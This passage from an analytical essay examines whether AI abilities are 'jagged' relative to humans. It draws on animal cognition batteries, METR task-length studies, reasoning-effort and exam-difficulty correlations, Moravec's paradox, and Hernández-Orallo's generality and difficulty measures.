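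They suggest replacing "narrow" and "general" intelligence with "familiar" and "strange" intelligence. A mind is familiar to the degree that it resembles us in its behavior, its inner workings, or both. They admit that these terms are human-centered, but prefer that to false objectivity. They also want anyone who uses the terms to say who "we" are, since a hunter-gatherer and a graduate student may find different minds familiar.

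This vocabulary separates two meanings of "jagged". In the table, 4.36 measures how strange H and M are to each other, while 2.74 and 2.55 measure how uneven each is on the chosen scale. Much of what people call jagged in AI may be strange rather than uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers that mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to see. Experiments suggest that the classifiers are responding consistently to features that people don't notice. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. A bizarre mistake is therefore weak evidence about a system's overall ability, though it may matter a lot to anyone who needs that task done.

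### Apes, monkeys and ravens

Researchers who compare animal species have run into the same difficulties. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues published the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that they gave to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. Ten tasks concern the physical world, such as keeping track of food under moving cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, and using a stick to reach a reward. The other six are social, such as copying a demonstration and following a person's gaze. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the battery to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons.

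| Comparison | Physical tasks (10) | Social tasks (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Children and chimpanzees | Very similar | Children ahead |
| Chimpanzees and macaques | Chimpanzees ahead on spatial understanding and tool use | Chimpanzees not ahead on any task |

Chimpanzees did about as well as children on the physical tasks but no better than macaques on the social ones, so the ranking of the species depends on the task. The scores fit equally well with describing the children as unusually good at social tasks or the apes as unusually bad at them.

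An overall ranking would again depend on the weights. The social tasks make up 37.5% of the total if every task counts equally, but 50% if the physical and social groups count equally. If children and chimpanzees tie on the physical tasks, switching to the second weighting would make the children's overall lead a third larger.

In these comparisons, one species leads on some tasks and roughly ties on others. It would be stronger evidence if each species beat the other at something. With only 13 macaques, the researchers could also have missed modest differences.

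A more basic problem, according to Schmitt and colleagues, is that the battery's designers were looking for specifically human skills, so the battery may underestimate both what other primates can do and how much the species differ. In the social tasks, a human experimenter did the pointing, looking and demonstrating, so the children had to understand a member of their own species, while the apes and monkeys had to understand a member of another.

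Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which answered with their beaks. The young ravens performed much like adult apes on quantities, causality and all three groups of social tasks, but struggled with other tasks. Pika and colleagues saw this as a reason to develop tests that aren't built around human skills. Ravens hide food and retrieve it later, and a battery with more tasks like that might rank the same animals differently.

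## How far do humans and AI systems find the same tasks hard?

Measured against each other, people and AI systems look uneven only when their relative strengths differ. If the order of difficulty were the same for both, AI systems would never do better on a task that people find harder than on one they find easier, and jaggedness in the most common sense of the word would disappear. Human difficulty would not help us predict what an AI system can do if the two orders were unrelated.

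The order of difficulty for humans partly matches the order for AI systems. The match is close across software tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours, but much weaker among the questions of a single exam.

Most studies measure agreement with a correlation, which is 1 if two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A correlation *r* translates roughly into the share of task pairs that have the same order for people and machines. If both kinds of difficulty are normally distributed, that share is

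½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

This gives the same order of difficulty for humans and AI systems in 60% of task pairs at a correlation of 0.3, 70% at 0.6 and 86% at 0.9. The remaining pairs are reversed, which makes a system jagged by the human standard. Even at a correlation of 0.9, about one pair in seven is reversed.

### Tasks that take people longer

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, where length means the time a person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from picking out a certain type of file by its name to speeding up a program for testing financial trades. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 others. For tasks that people had attempted, the length is the geometric mean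 of the successful times. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

*P* is the system's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon, *h*, is the human time at which its chance of success is 50%. The result is an agent characteristic curve, which plots one system's success rate against task difficulty, using human time as a proxy for difficulty.

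The time people take on these tasks predicts AI success well. Its logarithm accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates across models, a correlation of about −0.9. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse to predict how long tasks take people from the performance of AI models.

But averaging over models hides some of the mismatch. A single system's success rate falls gradually as tasks take people longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a system completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter, in human time, than those it completes 50% of the time. The gradual decline could be due to luck, if a system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found evidence that much of it isn't. They analyzed later METR data covering 228 tasks and 26 AI systems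 up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. If success depended only on human time and luck, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one system at one task would have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. So among tasks that take people equally long, some seem to be consistently easy for a given system and others consistently hard.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI systems than shorter ones. Moving a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

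We should expect the correlation to weaken somewhat in any narrow range. The range from 2 to 30 minutes covers less than a quarter of the doublings between one second and 30 hours. If tasks were spread evenly across those doublings and the relation were equally tight everywhere, a correlation of 0.9 over the whole range would drop to about 0.45 between 2 and 30 minutes. A nearly flat curve there means the correlation is even weaker than that.

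How long a task takes people also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI systems did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. Among tasks that took people equally long, AI systems also did worse on "messier" ones, such as those set in a changing environment.

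The relation may not extend far beyond software. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding that found only a low correlation between how long tasks take people and how well AI systems do on them. They also cite a 2026 study that found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of tasks that people do quickly but AI systems still failed.

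### A machine that ignores human effort

Even a strong correlation doesn't prove that machines and people find tasks hard for the same reasons. For example, a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display multiplies 8,764 by 9,387 instantly, while a person with pencil and paper has to do 16 small multiplications and add up the results. But the calculator can't display the nine-digit answer to 10,000 times 10,000, which a child can find by counting zeros. The length of the answer limits the calculator, regardless of how much effort the problem takes a person.

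Yet if someone gave the calculator hundreds of random multiplications of all sizes, its failures would match human difficulty fairly well, because larger numbers take people longer and are also more likely to overflow the display. The correlation would help predict which multiplications the calculator fails, but since it comes from the size of the numbers, it would mostly disappear among multiplications of similar size.

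Something similar could explain part of METR's result. Suppose an AI system has a 99% chance of getting each step of a task right and can't recover from a mistake. It will then complete a 69-step task about half the time. People also take longer on tasks with more steps, so the system's success would fall as human time rose, even if people and the system struggled with different steps. The number of steps might then predict success as well as human time does, which raises the question of whether difficulty can be computed from the task itself.

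### Problems that need more thought

Another way to compare difficulty is to measure effort instead of success. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the length of this working, counted in tokens (words and word fragments), roughly indicates how much computation a problem takes. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared this length with how long people take to respond.

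The published study covered seven kinds of reasoning problem, up from four in an early version. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and ARC-type colored-grid puzzles took the most. Within each kind of problem, the models also tended to produce longer reasoning on the problems that people spent longer on.

Agreement was much closer between kinds of problem than within them. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the correlation was 0.97 between the seven kinds and averaged 0.57 within a kind. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.57 puts about 69% of pairs in the same order. The 0.97 is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares only seven averages. Hu and Wang also tested two of OpenAI's open models on six of the tasks, leaving out the grid puzzles,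 and found correlations of about 0.89 between kinds and from 0.24 to 0.91 within them.

As Hu and Wang recount, Vankov and colleagues questioned whether the length of a model's working measures effort. They observed that a model may write at length about 2 + 2, and suggested that models have merely learned how much to write. But Hu and Wang found that models wrote longer working for harder types of arithmetic problem in 47 of 48 comparisons. They also found that having to carry slowed people down reliably when the numbers were in digits but not when they were in words, and the length of the larger model's working followed the same pattern. A general habit of writing a lot seems unlikely to produce such a specific match.

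Still, how well a machine's effort tracks human effort depends partly on how people trained it, not just on the problems. Hu and Wang report that when researchers trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones, the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34, although the small models still produced long working.

The length of a model's working could also reflect cues in the wording of a problem. A model might have learned that certain forms of logical argument are tricky and write more whenever it sees one. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tried to avoid this by using 160 pairs of everyday observations. The task was to pick the better of two explanations for each pair, and nothing in the form of a question showed how hard it was. After adjusting for question length, Arthur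 found correlations of 0.23 to 0.55 between the response times of 120 people and the length of the working of seven reasoning models.

People and models also tended to miss the same questions, with a correlation of 0.67 between their accuracies. But on the questions DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, people chose the official answer only 48% of the time, slightly below chance. Some of these questions may have had debatable answers, in which case part of the agreement comes from flaws in the test.

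However, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used made-up words, found no general match between the models' working and the time people took. Effort is also only indirect evidence about jaggedness, which was defined earlier in terms of success. If a model works harder on the problems people find hard but solves all of them, its success rate is the same on every problem and can't be used to compare its order of difficulty with theirs.

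### Exam questions

Exams let us compare human and AI success directly, because thousands of questions come with records of how students did. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and both parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. They used the models' right and wrong answers to work out each question's population-based difficulty, with the models as the population.

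| Exam | Rank correlation between student and model difficulty | Questions that over 90% of models solved | The same, among the hardest third for students | Easiest third for students: questions that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.31 | 36% | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 46% | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 55% | 32% | 1.3% |

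These correlations are low. For medicine, only about 54% of pairs are in the same order, barely more than chance. This is partly because the models find most of the medical questions easy, which leaves little variation to compare. But that can't fully explain it, because if three quarters of the questions were tied as the easiest for models and the rest followed the students' order perfectly, the rank correlation would still be 0.76. The table suggests a more basic mismatch, since nearly all the models solved 76% of the medical questions overall and 70% of those that students found hardest. Medical questions may be hard for students largely because there is so much to remember, which is less of a problem for a system trained on an enormous amount of text.

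Many questions that are hard for students are easy for models, but hardly any of the questions students find easiest are too hard for most models. So on these exams, models rarely show the failures on simple tasks that make jaggedness surprising.

That was a greater concern with earlier models. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., Nature, 2024) tested models up to GPT-4 on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models did better on items that people considered easy, so their order of difficulty partly matched people's. But they made errors at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. The exam results suggest that errors on easy questions have become less common, though the comparison is loose. The last column of the table counts a question only if more than half of the models failed it, so it leaves out occasional mistakes by a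 single model.

Agreement also varies by subject. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, not just whether it answered correctly. This measure can show differences between questions even when a model gets nearly all of them right. Across 18 fairly small models, its correlation with the share of students who answered correctly was highest, at 0.32 to 0.56, for reading questions aimed at intermediate learners of English. On some history questions for fourth graders the correlation was negative, so the models tended to be more confident in the correct answer on questions that children found harder. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models can preserve much of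 the human order of difficulty, but that how much they preserve varies widely between subjects and tests.

A programming exam produced much closer agreement. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.87 between the pass rates of AI models and students. The statistics imply that the exam had only about eight problems, so the true correlation could be much lower. The models also passed some of the harder problems far more often than students did. Once a model finds the right method, it can quickly write working code, while students also have to debug their code and cope with exam pressure.

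Researchers can sometimes identify a feature that makes a task hard for a machine but matters much less to people. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that language models should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, because their basic training is to predict the next word. One test used a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so a person who applied it letter by letter would get either sentence right, though they might be somewhat slower with the unlikely one because they couldn't guess the next word.

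GPT-4 is an old model, and reasoning models do much better at such tasks. But McCoy and colleagues' 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, found that OpenAI's o1 was still more accurate when the answer was probable text, and used fewer tokens to reach it. So even when a model uses more tokens on the tasks it finds harder, the difficulty may come from something that people would hardly notice.

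### Which tasks get noticed

All of this seems to conflict with Moravec's paradox. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. People often repeat the paradox as a general rule that what is hard for humans is easy for AI and vice versa. If the rule were true, human and machine difficulty would be negatively correlated.

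In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) claims only that how hard a task is for humans and how hard it is for AI are at best weakly correlated. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Building on Moravec's explanation, Erdil argues that evolution improved perception and movement over a very long time and under strong selection pressure, while abstract reasoning is too recent to have improved as much. AI developers therefore have a harder time matching people at the older skills.

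Erdil also suggests that this seems paradoxical because people tend to think a skill is hard if the best are far better at it than everyone else. Evolution has left little variation in skills such as seeing and walking, so they seem easy, even though the brain may need elaborate machinery for them. If this is right, some of the mismatch comes from people calling a task easy when nearly everyone can do it, even if it takes the brain a lot of work.

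Erdil expects an underlying correlation between how hard a task is for humans and how hard it is for AI, because brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways. Natural selection, on this view, has partly hidden the correlation. Erdil presents the account as speculative, but it predicts that AI should automate mathematics and software engineering before plumbing and surgery, because people differ more in the first two skills. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 fits this prediction well, although famous successes at tasks that are very hard for people are also especially likely to be noticed.

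According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on normaltech.ai, nobody has ever tested the paradox, and it reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on. The essay divides tasks into four groups. Judging the brightness of an image and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both people and AI, so nobody remarks on them. Predicting stock prices and identifying hit songs are hard for both, and there is too little progress on them to discuss. That leaves tasks that are easy only for people, which are good tests of progress, and tasks that are easy only for AI, which make good products. A forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, attributes the paradox to a similar bias, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

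An invented example illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and AI, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people, and 10 are easy only for AI. The correlation between human and AI difficulty is then 0.6. If writers discuss all 20 mismatches but only 2 tasks from each of the matching groups, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.67. Readers would conclude that people and AI have nearly opposite abilities, although 80 of the 100 tasks are easy for both or hard for both.

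The objection is a good reason to distrust lists of striking failures, including the ones that made the word "jagged" popular. It also applies to some benchmarks, because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, test designers often deliberately pick problems that current models struggle with compared to people. But the objection doesn't show that the true correlation is high. Each of the four groups contains endlessly many tasks, so the correlation depends on how someone samples them.

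Task selection can also make agreement look stronger than it is. METR could time people only on tasks they could complete, so its collection, like ARC-AGI-3, leaves out anything that only a machine can do. Erdil gives the example of reading 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answering complex questions about them. Adding many such tasks to METR's collection would weaken the relation between how long tasks take people and how often AI systems succeed at them.

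The studies of exams and software at least partly test the general rule, because the researchers didn't choose individual questions for being surprising. Almost all the correlations they found are positive, which is evidence against the idea that tasks get easier for AI as they get harder for people. But none of those tests involves walking across a room or picking up a cup, so they don't show whether Moravec was right about perception and movement.

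## Can difficulty be measured without asking who succeeds?

The comparisons so far have measured difficulty by how many students answered a question correctly, how long professionals took to do a task, or how many models passed. These measures all change with the group being tested. If difficulty could be measured from the tasks themselves, an AI system could be uneven by a standard that doesn't depend on people's strengths and weaknesses.

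Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) make a detailed attempt in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call an agent (a person, animal or program) fully general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is.

Their opening example has two agents that each solve 15 of 24 problems, with four problems in each of six tasks. The first agent solves at least one problem in every task, and its scores have a variance of 0.016 across tasks. The second fails two tasks completely, and its variance is 0.203. The first looks more even, but when the problems are sorted by difficulty, it is about equally unreliable at every level. It also fails every problem in one of four subject areas. The second consistently solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones, which makes it the more general of the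 two by this standard.

### From a success curve to one number

The measure requires a difficulty function, which assigns each task a difficulty *h*. Plotting the agent's success rate *ψ*(*h*) against *h* gives its agent characteristic curve.

The agent's capability is the area under the curve:

*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond has a capability of 4. Adding more easy problems to the test would raise the agent's average score but not its capability, because capability counts each level of difficulty once, regardless of how many problems the testers wrote for it.

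The next quantity also adds up the agent's successes, but weights each by its difficulty:

*M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Dividing *M* by *Ψ* gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes. If the agent solves everything up to its capability and nothing beyond, that average is exactly half its capability, so 2*M* equals *Ψ*². If it has the same capability but misses some easy tasks and solves some harder ones, *M* is larger. Spread measures the excess:

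*S* = √(2*M* − *Ψ*²)

Taking the square root puts the result back in units of difficulty. Generality is 1/*S*, so it is infinite for an agent with no spread.

When the curve only falls, we can think of the agent as having a limit that varies from one attempt to the next, and as succeeding whenever a task's difficulty is below that limit. Capability is then the average limit, and spread is the limit's standard deviation. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for normally distributed limits, but it holds for any falling curve.

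### Three agents with the same capability

Suppose that difficulty runs from 0 to 8 and that three agents each have a capability of 4.

| Agent | What it solves | Average difficulty of successes | *M* | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything from 0 to 4, nothing above | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | Half the tasks at every level | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| C | Nothing below 4, everything from 4 to 8 | 6 | 24 | 5.66 |

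For B, 2*M* is 32 and *Ψ*² is 16, so the square root of the difference is 4. No agent with a capability of 4 on this range can have a larger spread than C. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalized generality to compare tests with different scales. It is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

B has the flattest profile, with a 50% success rate at every level, while A's success rate drops from 100% to 0%. If jaggedness meant differences in success rate between levels, B would be perfectly smooth and A would be very jagged. Measured by spread, A is smoother than B, because spread measures whether an agent's successes follow the order of difficulty. This is close to the most common meaning of "jagged", except that the order no longer has to come from people.

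Perfect generality would also make agents easy to compare. If two agents both had no spread, the more capable one would solve everything the other solves, so neither agent's pattern of successes and failures would seem strange next to the other's.

Reversing the order of difficulty, so that a task rated 1 becomes a 7 and a task rated 7 becomes a 1, changes the spreads of A and C even though no agent has answered any question differently. A now solves only the tasks from 4 to 8, and its spread is 5.66. C solves everything up to 4, and its spread is 0. B's spread stays at 4. The formula uses no human scores, but it doesn't provide the order of difficulty either, so any claim that an agent is general depends on where that order came from.

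### A formula that penalizes capability

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should evaluate language models by their generality rather than their intelligence. They point out that two models with the same average score may be very different, because one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore want a measure that depends on the shape of the agent characteristic curve. Their formula for spread is

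*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

where *h̄* is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. They present it as following the 2021 measure, but it measures something else, namely how far the successes lie from their own average, wherever that average is.

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty *c* has *h̄* = *c*/2 and *S*² = *c*³/12. If *c* rises from 4 to 8, the spread *S* grows from 2.31 to 6.53, and generality falls from 0.43 to 0.15. The agent is less general by this formula, even though it has kept all its abilities and gained many new ones. The 2021 spread is 0 in both cases.

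The formula also doesn't distinguish agent A from agent C, since both have a spread of 2.31. It even fails on Dhar and colleagues' own example. On the scale from 0 to 8, a model that fails only below 1 and a model that fails only above 7 have the same spread, because each solves a range 7 units long. An agent that could solve only the tasks between 7.9 and 8 would have a generality of about 110, far higher than that of an agent that could solve everything.

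This looks like a mistake in the formula rather than in the case for studying the curve. Using the 2021 spread would fix it.

### Difficulty as the length of a solution

One possible measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on who succeeds is the amount of computation a solution needs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of characters, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can print a million 1s, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses has to be about as long as the list itself.

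Kolmogorov complexity has two drawbacks as a measure of difficulty. No procedure can compute it for every object, and it ignores running time, so a short program that takes a billion years counts as simple. A variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, called Kt, deals with both. It is the lowest value, over all programs that produce the object, of

length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

A 30-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt of 30 + 10 = 40, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Kt uses the logarithm of the running time so that each added unit means roughly twice as much work for a blind search. One more bit of length doubles the number of candidate programs to try, and doubling the running time also doubles the work.

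*C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) describes a test that uses Kt to grade the difficulty of letter series like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. It alternates between the series a, z, y, x and the series a, c, e, so the next letter is g. People's success was related to the computed difficulty, and their test scores correlated with their IQ results.

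Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reused answers from 48 people and added answers from 12 programs. Most of the people were more general than many of the programs. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions in the alphabet did very well overall, with capabilities between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that fitted their method but failed simple ones that didn't.

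These two programs are jagged when difficulty is measured by Kt, which doesn't depend on how people did. But Kt and human difficulty largely agree on this test, so the result tells us little about cases where they disagree. People also chose letter series as the test, and the series make sense only to someone who knows the order of the alphabet. The programs were simple, and several gave the same letter every time. Of those, the one that always answered "a" was rated the most general because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy problems.

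*SuperARC*, a more recent paper by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, applies a similar idea to AI models. It estimates the algorithmic complexity of number sequences and calls its test "human-agnostic". Models built to forecast series of numbers became less accurate as the sequences became more complex. On binary sequences with a hidden pattern, the best of three models predicted the last digit 70% of the time, while the other two barely reached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

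The models tested are older, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The test also uses the researchers' own method of estimating complexity both to grade the sequences and to set the standard for predicting them. A model that found a different but equally good pattern might therefore look worse than it is.

### What a large spread can mean

Machines are sometimes more general than people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also looked at a test in which people and simple learning programs had to work out from rewards what to do. The two groups had similar capability across 140 experiments, but the programs were more general.

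That comparison is harder to interpret because it used each group's average curve. If one person solves everything up to difficulty 2 and another everything up to 6, each has a spread of 0, but their average curve is 100% up to 2 and 50% from there to 6, which has a spread of 2. In general, the square of a group's spread is the average of its members' squared spreads plus the variance of their capabilities. If the people differed more in capability than the programs did, which seems likely, some of the people's extra spread comes from averaging their curves.

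Individual people can also be quite uneven by this measure. In a test with 496 participants and 23 mazes, a maze's difficulty depended on features such as its size and the number of steps required. The average normalized generality was only 0.31, and about 13% of participants were below zero, meaning they tended to fail on the easier mazes. Some of them may have used a strategy, such as staying near the middle, that worked only on certain mazes. With so few mazes per person, luck probably also played a part.

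A test of object recognition supports the more familiar view that machines' abilities are more uneven. Humans, monkeys and six artificial neural networks briefly saw a distorted picture and had to choose the matching object. Humans had the highest generality. Humans and monkeys always scored above 60% on the least distorted pictures, but none of the networks did. The difficulty scale was based on physical features of the distortions, such as those that might affect an eye, but a change that hardly affects an eye may still greatly affect a network.

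The clearest example of this problem is a memory test for ten rats. The rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had already encountered, and the measure of difficulty was the number of smells to remember, up to 71. Most rats did about equally well however many smells there were, so their curves were nearly flat and their generality was low.

The rats may have been specialists, good at some smells and bad at others, or the number of smells may not be what makes the task hard for a rat. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take the flat curves as a reason to doubt that rats have a fixed memory capacity beyond which they fail. We can't tell from the measure alone whether the agent is uneven or the difficulty function is unsuitable, because in both cases the successes don't follow the supposed order of difficulty.

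### Two scales for the same flowers

Two difficulty functions can disagree even when neither depends on who succeeds. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with the iris dataset, which contains the petal and sepal lengths and widths of 150 flowers from three species. They took 419 classifiers, programs that try to name the species from these measurements, and rated each flower's difficulty in two ways.

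One scale counts how many of the ten flowers most similar to a given flower belong to another species. The other counts how many questions about the flower's measurements a decision tree goes through before assigning it a species.

| | Similar flowers of another species | Questions in a decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable classifier | Neural network | Linear discriminant |
| Most general classifier | Decision tree combined with naive Bayes | Support vector machine |
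| Correlation between capability and normalized generality | −0.32 | 0.11 |

The measures all change with the difficulty scale. More capable classifiers tended to be less general on the first scale but very slightly more general on the second, even though the classifiers had given the same answers in both cases.

The change of winner may not mean much, since the second scale hardly separates the best classifiers. The most general one has a spread of 0.368, and the most capable has 0.379. The reversal of the correlation is more worrying because it affects a conclusion about the whole group. Whether capable systems usually appear narrow depends on which scale is used.

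### When no formula exists

Most AI benchmarks don't come with a formula for difficulty, but researchers can infer difficulty from the results. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) did this in an earlier version of the generality measure, presented in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*. They applied the measure to collections of video games and counted a game as difficult if only the more able AI systems did well at it. This is population-based difficulty, and they warn that the results may change if the set of systems changes.

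If a population gains many copies of a program that solves only a few hard problems, those problems become easy by definition. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that the other agents could then look like the strange ones. Programs are easy to copy, so a population of AI systems is a particularly unstable basis for a difficulty scale.

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo illustrate generality with a pocket calculator. An ordinary one is general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers that are too long for it, but one that could multiply only even numbers would not be. This judgment depends heavily on how difficulty is measured. The eight-digit calculator discussed earlier has a spread of 0 if difficulty is the length of the answer, but it has some spread if difficulty is the effort a person needs, because it fails at 10,000 times 10,000, which is easy for a person.

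Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *CurveShift* that inferring difficulty from models' answers is circular when the aim is to learn how models' abilities relate to difficulty. They studied 66 language models on 1,055 programming problems that people had labeled easy, medium or hard before any model attempted them. Across all models, the success rates were 83% on easy problems, 45% on medium ones and 18% on hard ones.

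Meng and colleagues asked whether newer models' curves have only moved up or have also changed shape. On METR's software tasks, progress seems to have shifted toward harder tasks, but they found that a statistical model with a single rising ability reproduces most of this pattern, since newer systems have little room left to improve on easy tasks. A smaller effect remained on the programming problems. Models released after September 2024 solved hard problems somewhat more often than expected from their results on the other problems, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%.

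Such a gain makes models more capable but less general by the 2021 measure. If each label covers one unit of difficulty, the three average success rates give a spread of 0.97. Raising only the last rate to 25% increases the spread to 1.04. A system can lower its spread by becoming more reliable on easy tasks, but scattered success on hard tasks raises it.

The labels avoid the circularity by taking the order of difficulty from people. That is reasonable for a study of how models change over time, but it means the curves show unevenness relative to human difficulty.

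Another option is to measure several features of a task separately. *Breakpoint* (2025) plots coding agents' success rates against two scales, one for the complexity of a piece of code and one for difficulties from the system around it. Each agent then has two curves, and it may be more general on one than the other.

### Is any scale better than the others?

In *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a master's thesis supervised by Hernández-Orallo, Halmes (2013) had already objected that "any agent independent difficulty measure is ambiguous". The thesis simulates groups of agents that divide problems among themselves, and Halmes gives this ambiguity as a reason for the experimenter not to tell the group how hard each problem is.

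If *h* puts problems in the right order, so do its logarithm, its square and any other function that rises with it, and the order gives no reason to prefer one of these scales. The choice of scale doesn't matter for an agent with no spread, because it has no spread on any of them. But it can matter a great deal for other agents, such as an agent X that solves everything from difficulty 1 to 5 and an agent Y that solves everything from 0 to 3 and from 7 to 8.

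| Scale | Spread of X | Spread of Y |
|---|---|---|
| √*h* | 1.57 | 0.58 |
| *h* | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| *h*² | 6.93 | 34.64 |

X and Y are equally general on the original scale. Taking square roots makes Y look more general, because it shrinks the gap before Y's successes on hard tasks. Squaring stretches that gap and makes X look far more general, even though all three scales put the tasks in the same order.

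The same problem arises with real data, such as Kwa and colleagues' success curves for AI systems. If each doubling of human time counts as one unit of difficulty, a typical curve implies a spread of roughly 2.6 to 3.4 units. If each minute counts as one unit, the curve falls so slowly that the area under it is infinite, and neither the system's capability nor its spread can be calculated.

Halmes also doubts that a single order of difficulty exists. One example is a drawing of a bus seen from the side, with no door visible. The question is which way the bus is going. The answer is left, because in countries that drive on the right the door would otherwise be visible. Most preschool children reportedly get this right, but most adults can't work it out. In another example, nine specialists work on the hardest of three problems, and the group does better on it than on the easiest (87.0% versus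 83.9%). Halmes concludes that a valid measure of difficulty has to be specific to an agent.

Two years later, Hernández-Orallo in effect replied with *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), which defines a task's difficulty by the resources needed to find an acceptable way of doing it. The simplest version applies Kt to methods instead of letter series. Difficulty is then the lowest value of program length plus the logarithm of running time, among all programs that do the task well enough.

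Each unit on this scale stands for a doubling of the search, which is a reason to prefer it to its square or its logarithm. By this measure, the bus puzzle is easy if a very simple line of reasoning solves it, even though some adults miss it. Likewise, a problem can remain hard even if nine specialists make a group good at it. Specialization is therefore no reason to give up on the scale, because the scale can detect it. Halmes partly anticipated this in a footnote, which allows that a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity might one day define difficulty for intelligence tests.

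The reply is a convincing defense of measuring difficulty by resources rather than on an arbitrary scale. But some choices remain, as one of Hernández-Orallo's own examples shows. Researchers have tested dolphins, sea lions and many other animals on choosing the panel with fewer dots. A program can do this without counting the dots. It checks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer points land on a dot. It is right 57.5% of the time with one point per panel, 74.6% with 10, 85.0% with 50 and 86.8% with 100.

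The task's difficulty therefore depends on how well it must be done. Ten points are enough to reach 70%, and 50 are enough to reach the 80% that many animal studies require. If running time is proportional to the number of points, going from 10 to 50 adds about 2.3 units of difficulty. This method could not be used if the task required perfection.

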